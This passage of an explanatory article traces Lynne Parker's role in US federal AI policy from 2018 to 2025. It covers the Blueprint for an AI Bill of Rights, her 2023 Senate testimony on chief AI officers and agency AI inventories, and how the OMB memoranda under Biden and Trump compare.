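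The process also depended on agencies sending OMB their plans. Engler judged that only the Department of Health and Human Services had taken the task seriously. The Department of Energy replied that it had no information to give. Engler suspected that the change of administration and agencies' lack of enthusiasm for an order from Trump were partly to blame. Venkatasubramanian called the missed deadlines a failure.

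The Blueprint is meant for anyone who builds, uses or oversees an automated system, and it lists tenant screening as an example. Under the Blueprint, the software company should test its program for racial disparities before selling it. It should check whether eviction records bring race into the score indirectly, and if so remove them or limit their weight. It should also let independent evaluators examine the program and publish the results where possible. The landlord should tell the applicant that a program scored her, explain the result, and give her quick access to a person who can correct the error about the dropped case. If the racial disparity is serious and the company cannot reduce it enough, the landlord should reconsider using the program.

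Both documents compare software with human judgement. Under OMB's guidance, a program that lowers an existing risk should presumably be allowed. Under the Blueprint, however, a program must at least match existing human performance before anyone uses it, and the company and landlord still have the other steps to take.

The applicant could not have enforced either document in court. If the landlord ignored every recommendation in the Blueprint, the applicant would have to rely on older laws such as the Fair Housing Act. HUD could help more by explaining how it interprets that Act. Valuation Review, a trade publication for property appraisers, reported that HUD planned to issue guidance on tenant-screening algorithms, one of several commitments that agencies made around the Blueprint's release. HUD published the guidance in May 2024.

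### "Teeth" and the "ripple effect"

At the Nextgov event, two days after the Blueprint was published, Parker said that it "doesn't have any teeth" but would have a "ripple effect", because the White House can influence companies and agencies by recommending an approach in public. Venkatasubramanian also defended the document, telling Hendrix that it might never have appeared if the team had held out for a binding law. Engler agreed that it was useful but thought it was a mistake to call an advisory paper a bill of rights.

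The AI Bill of Rights had some influence. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), Biden cited it as he opened a discussion of AI's risks that April. His October 2023 executive order on AI listed the Blueprint among the steps it built on. HUD's guidance is a more practical result, though HUD officials were already working on bias in housing and might have issued it anyway. Most of these effects depended on who was president, and the 2023 order did not outlast Biden's term.

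A more serious criticism concerned the police and the security services. The disclaimer says that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement and intelligence work. Yu told the Brookings Institution audience that this had left him "extremely troubled", since people most need protection in these areas. The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* quotes ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, who welcomed the principles but said there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs". The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the announcement by Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, had itself drawn attention to the problem by mentioning fathers whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

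The Blueprint's reply is that police sometimes have good reason not to tell a suspect which tools they are using, and that agencies remain subject to the courts, privacy law and existing safeguards, including Trump's Executive Order 13960. The point about secrecy is reasonable for an investigation in progress. The appeal to existing safeguards is weaker, because the order exempts intelligence and national security and does not apply to state and local police, who make most arrests in the United States. Venkatasubramanian conceded that there was "very little governance" of the AI tools investigators use, partly because they use them long before a case reaches a courtroom. Yu accepted that the politics of the time probably required the disclaimer, and on balance he still called the Blueprint a major step forward.

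## Her departure in August 2022 and her account of the period

### The announcement

Parker announced on LinkedIn on a Monday in August 2022 that she was leaving. She wrote that she was "this week concluding my 6-year service in the U.S. Government", counting four years at OSTP and two at NSF. She added that she was proud of what she and her colleagues had accomplished "over three Administrations". In the passages FedScoop quoted, she names no president and gives no reason for leaving.

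An OSTP spokesperson told FedScoop that Parker was leaving after four years on loan to return to the University of Tennessee in time for the new academic year. The spokesperson called this routine because Congress had set up OSTP expecting experts to join "for short stints". Her loan had also reached its legal limit.

Some reports nevertheless call her departure a resignation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote at the time that she had "recently resigned", and MeriTalk used the same word three years later. None of the coverage points to a dispute over policy, and she left when the loan ended. The loan's time limit is better evidence against a dispute than the spokesperson's praise, because offices usually praise people who leave. The White House could still have offered her an ordinary federal job, but it is not publicly known whether it did or whether she would have wanted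 one.

### The office after Parker

The White House named no successor when she left. The first known addition to the office's leadership was Mark Latonero, who became deputy director, a new position, early in 2023, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Mark Latonero for New Role at National AI Initiative Office*. He came on detail from NIST, where he had worked with the team behind the AI Risk Management Framework. He said he would belong to both OSTP's technology team and its science and society team, which Alondra Nelson had led while it prepared the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

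OSTP (2023) listed Wade Shen as director of the National AI Initiative Office as of 2 October 2023. Shen was also a senior adviser to Arati Prabhakar, who by then ran OSTP. Karen Kornbluh, a former ambassador to the OECD, later held the post and left in January 2025, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*. She led work on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which went well beyond the research coordination that had taken up much of Parker's time.

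Tess deBlanc-Knowles, already a senior policy adviser in the office, took over Parker's unfinished projects. She co-chaired the National AI Research Resource task force and oversaw the new version of the national research plan, according to NSF. The task force's final report and the plan both came out later than Parker had predicted, the plan not until May 2023.

### Her account as she left

In an interview with Federal News Network, Parker said federal agencies had "built up their capacity and prioritization of AI" and had thought hard about how to use it without causing harm. AI.gov listed more than 20 agency strategy documents at the time, and Parker said agencies were acting on them. She saw good progress in every area of the research plan, though questions remained for future work.

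She defended the National AI Research Resource as a way of "democratizing access", arguing that the country would need "the full and diverse talent of the nation" to keep its lead in AI research. This is a good argument for letting more people do research, but it answers concerns about the power of the big technology companies less completely. The task force's design relied partly on commercial cloud services, so a researcher at a small college who gained access to powerful computers could still be using Amazon's or Google's.

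Most of the rest of the interview was about talent, which Parker called the "key determinant" of competitiveness. She said OPM was taking steps to create a job category for AI work and was looking for programmes that could rotate AI specialists through agencies. She praised a new AI track in the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which brings outside experts into government temporarily. But she called the shortage of AI talent "a tough challenge" that had lasted for years.

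Parker had worked for presidents of both parties and had no obvious reason to favour either. But she had been part of nearly all of the period, and much of what she described was her own work, which gave her a reason to present it as one steady effort. She was also still speaking as a White House official. Her evidence of progress was largely plans, programmes and growing staff capacity, which show that agencies were busy but not whether they properly controlled their AI systems. She was much more critical on that subject after she left.

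### What she told the Senate in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Parker testified at a hearing on AI in government held by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. By then she was an associate vice chancellor at the University of Tennessee and ran its AI for Tennessee Initiative. *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* (Parker, 2023) makes ten recommendations, most of which address three gaps.

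The first gap was guidance from OMB. Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act of 2020 had both required OMB to advise agencies on their own use of AI, but more than two years later it had not done so. Parker said the lack of guidance was slowing the responsible adoption of AI. She was "heartened" that the White House had just promised a draft for that summer, and asked OMB to put enough staff and money into it.

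Agencies also had no job category for AI specialists. The government sorts its civilian jobs into "occupational series", which agencies use to describe posts and judge who is qualified. The AI in Government Act required OPM to establish or update one for AI. Parker explained that few universities offered degrees in AI, so agencies could not simply look for candidates with one. She had said nine months earlier that OPM was working on the category, and was now asking OPM to make it a priority.

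Finally, by Parker's account, nobody was coordinating how agencies used AI in their daily work. Her former office, which she had founded, coordinated research, education, training and outreach. A centre at the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, helped them adopt the technology. Neither was responsible for leading agencies in governing their own systems. The limit on Parker's office came from the Act itself.

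The first two gaps show that a law does not always protect a policy. Congress had required the guidance and the job category, but OMB and OPM had still not delivered them. Another law passed in the same period had produced much less than the National AI Initiative Act, which gave Parker a functioning office.

She put it more bluntly in answer to senators' questions. The government was suffering from "a lack of leadership and prioritization" on AI, she said, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker proposes council to oversee and coordinate govt use of AI*. Her remedy was to give named people the responsibility:

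- Every agency would have a chief AI officer, who would write its AI strategy and coordinate how it designed, bought and used AI. An existing official, such as the chief information officer, could take on the role, but Parker stressed that it needed different expertise.
- These officers would meet in a council led jointly by OMB and the National AI Initiative Office. OMB already oversaw agencies' budgets, purchasing and performance. OSTP had technical expertise and contacts outside government.
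- Congress would require agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which was voluntary.

The framework proposal had a practical advantage, because agencies could start without waiting for OMB. It also fitted Parker's long-standing view that rules should depend on how AI is used. She noted that agencies were using AI to predict hurricane paths and schedule maintenance, uses that do not threaten anyone's civil rights. An assessment under the framework would help an agency separate these uses from those that need closer control.

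She also proposed public AI strategies for every agency, money set aside for new uses of AI, and a standard description of AI jobs and skills modelled on an existing one for cybersecurity. She asked Congress to authorise and fund the National AI Research Resource. Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired the committee, told FedScoop that chief AI officers and a council were "something we've got to look at". He saw growing agreement on the need for clear lines of accountability, but warned that the details of legislation would be harder.

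### Why agencies were slow to follow Executive Order 13960

Parker had a particular interest in Executive Order 13960 because she had led the committee of agency officials that drafted it, according to FedScoop's *Ex-White House official says improved artificial intelligence inventories could help OMB guidance*, an account of an interview she gave later in 2023.

The order's best-known requirement was that agencies inventory their AI every year. Twenty departments and agencies had published their inventories by 10 May 2023, and Parker had told senators that the government's uses of AI were becoming "increasingly transparent". She was more critical in the interview, calling the inventories "spotty" and "inconsistent". FedScoop had found that they differed in format, timing and detail, and that some left out notable uses.

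Parker gave two reasons. Trump had signed the order in his last weeks in office, and Biden's officials arrived with other priorities, which kept OMB and the agencies busy. She did not think these offices "had the cycles", meaning the time and staff. She also said the administration had not told them that the order mattered. The government's chief information officers had issued instructions for the first year's inventories, but that effort "was, frankly, trying to check a box". Agencies had focused on having something to report and had not considered how anyone would use the information.

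This is the clearest comparison of the two administrations in her public remarks, and it suggests less harmony between them than her farewell message did. It is also convenient for her, since someone who drafted an order will naturally look for faults in how others carried it out. The order also lacked outside enforcement and guaranteed funding, which cannot have helped its implementation.

Other evidence supports her main point. Engler had suspected that the change of president also hurt OMB's 2020 guidance on private-sector AI. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) says that earlier assessments had found "weak and inconsistent implementation" of Executive Order 13960, Trump's 2019 order on AI, and the AI in Government Act. Trump's own officials had almost two years to carry out the 2019 order, so the change of party cannot fully explain the weak implementation. Agencies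 seem to have been slow to carry out AI directives in general, whether from Congress or the president.

Parker stayed in the White House for the first 20 months after Trump signed the order and knew its purpose as well as anyone, but that did not solve the problem either. OMB and the agencies' chief information officers were responsible for the inventories, and she could not give them instructions.

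She suggested designing the inventories around their three purposes, which were to inform the public, let agencies learn from one another and help OMB write its guidance. For instance, OMB could have agencies sort their uses into categories that matter for policy. Better instructions had already helped the Department of Energy, which said it could compile a fuller list once OMB had clarified which projects counted as research and were therefore exempt under the order.

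Parker also pointed to work that OMB and OPM did not appear to have finished. OMB was supposed to produce a plan for its guidance, and OPM a list of rotation programmes with advice on how to bring in more AI experts. OPM told FedScoop that it was still waiting to collect data. Parker thought OMB's guidance mattered more than the inventories because agencies needed consistent rules for applying the order's principles.

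### What became of her proposals

Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for the guidance, and OMB issued it in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The administration also set up a Chief AI Officers Council to coordinate them (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*). The government had thus adopted three of Parker's main proposals within a year of her testimony. She was probably not the only cause, since Peters had already spoken of a growing consensus.

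Parker had wanted Congress to create the officers and the council by law. Biden's officials instead used an executive order and a memorandum, which was quicker but let the next president change or abolish the officers and the council. NSF opened a pilot of the research resource in January 2024 without waiting for the legislation she had requested.

### Her return in 2025

After Trump won the 2024 election, he named Parker counsellor to Michael Kratsios, her former superior and now the head of OSTP, and executive director of the president's council of outside science advisers, according to TechTarget. She returned to government in January 2025 and became OSTP's principal deputy director.

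That April, OMB replaced Biden's memorandum with a new one, M-25-21. The White House (2025) quoted Parker in its announcement, so she publicly backed the change, though it is not known whether she helped to write the new text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) criticised the "risk-averse approach" of Biden's administration and said chief AI officers would now serve as "change agents". In 2023 Parker had given them a task that put as much emphasis on responsible use as on adoption. Agencies still had these officers in the autumn of 2026. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* lists the one at the Department of Health and Human Services as acting chief super intelligence officer.

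Parker left again in August 2025, after about seven months. In a LinkedIn post that MeriTalk quoted, she said she had come back to help the office "hit the ground running" and was now "returning to retirement" in Tennessee. The achievements that MeriTalk listed from the post, including work on drones and AI education, were all from 2025. Her 2023 remarks appear to be her last detailed public comments on the 2018–2022 period.

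### The rules that survived three administrations

The same month, Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the law professor Andrew Selbst compared the two OMB memoranda for Brookings. In *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) describe AI policy in general as "an ideologically polarized battleground" but find an exception in the rules for the government's own use of AI. They trace these rules from Executive Order 13960 through Biden's memorandum to Trump's replacement.

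Both memoranda single out "high-impact" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, health care or decisions about public services. Before using such a system, an agency must take precautions that include testing, an assessment of the system's likely effects, human oversight and a way for people to appeal, unless it receives a waiver. Both memoranda also keep the chief AI officers, their council and the public inventories. In their 2024 inventories, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, 227 of them high-impact.

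The two memoranda differ most on fairness and notice. Biden's told agencies to reduce harmful bias even where it broke no law, while Trump's covers only unlawful discrimination. Trump separately ordered the government to disregard "disparate impact", the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results, even if no one intended it. His memorandum also dropped the duty to tell people when a high-impact system has affected them. Someone who loses a benefit because software flagged the claim as fraudulent might never learn that software was involved, and would find the decision harder to contest.

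Friedler and Selbst compare what the documents require, and they doubt whether the administration will follow its own rules. Agencies also got more time to bring high-impact systems into line. Biden's deadline was 1 December 2024, and the new one was 15 April 2026, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Denford and colleagues, writing after that date, found that the two administrations had used similar mechanisms for different purposes. Biden's officials had mainly wanted to coordinate AI governance, while Trump's wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, which the three authors thought could produce uneven results across agencies.

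The law partly explains the continuity. The AI in Government Act still required OMB to give agencies guidance, so Trump's officials had good reason to replace Biden's memorandum instead of just withdrawing it. But the Act did not require them to keep so much of the memorandum's content. They may have found this easier because the rules bind only the government and cost private companies little, and because the first version of the principles had come from Trump, in an order that Parker's committee had drafted.
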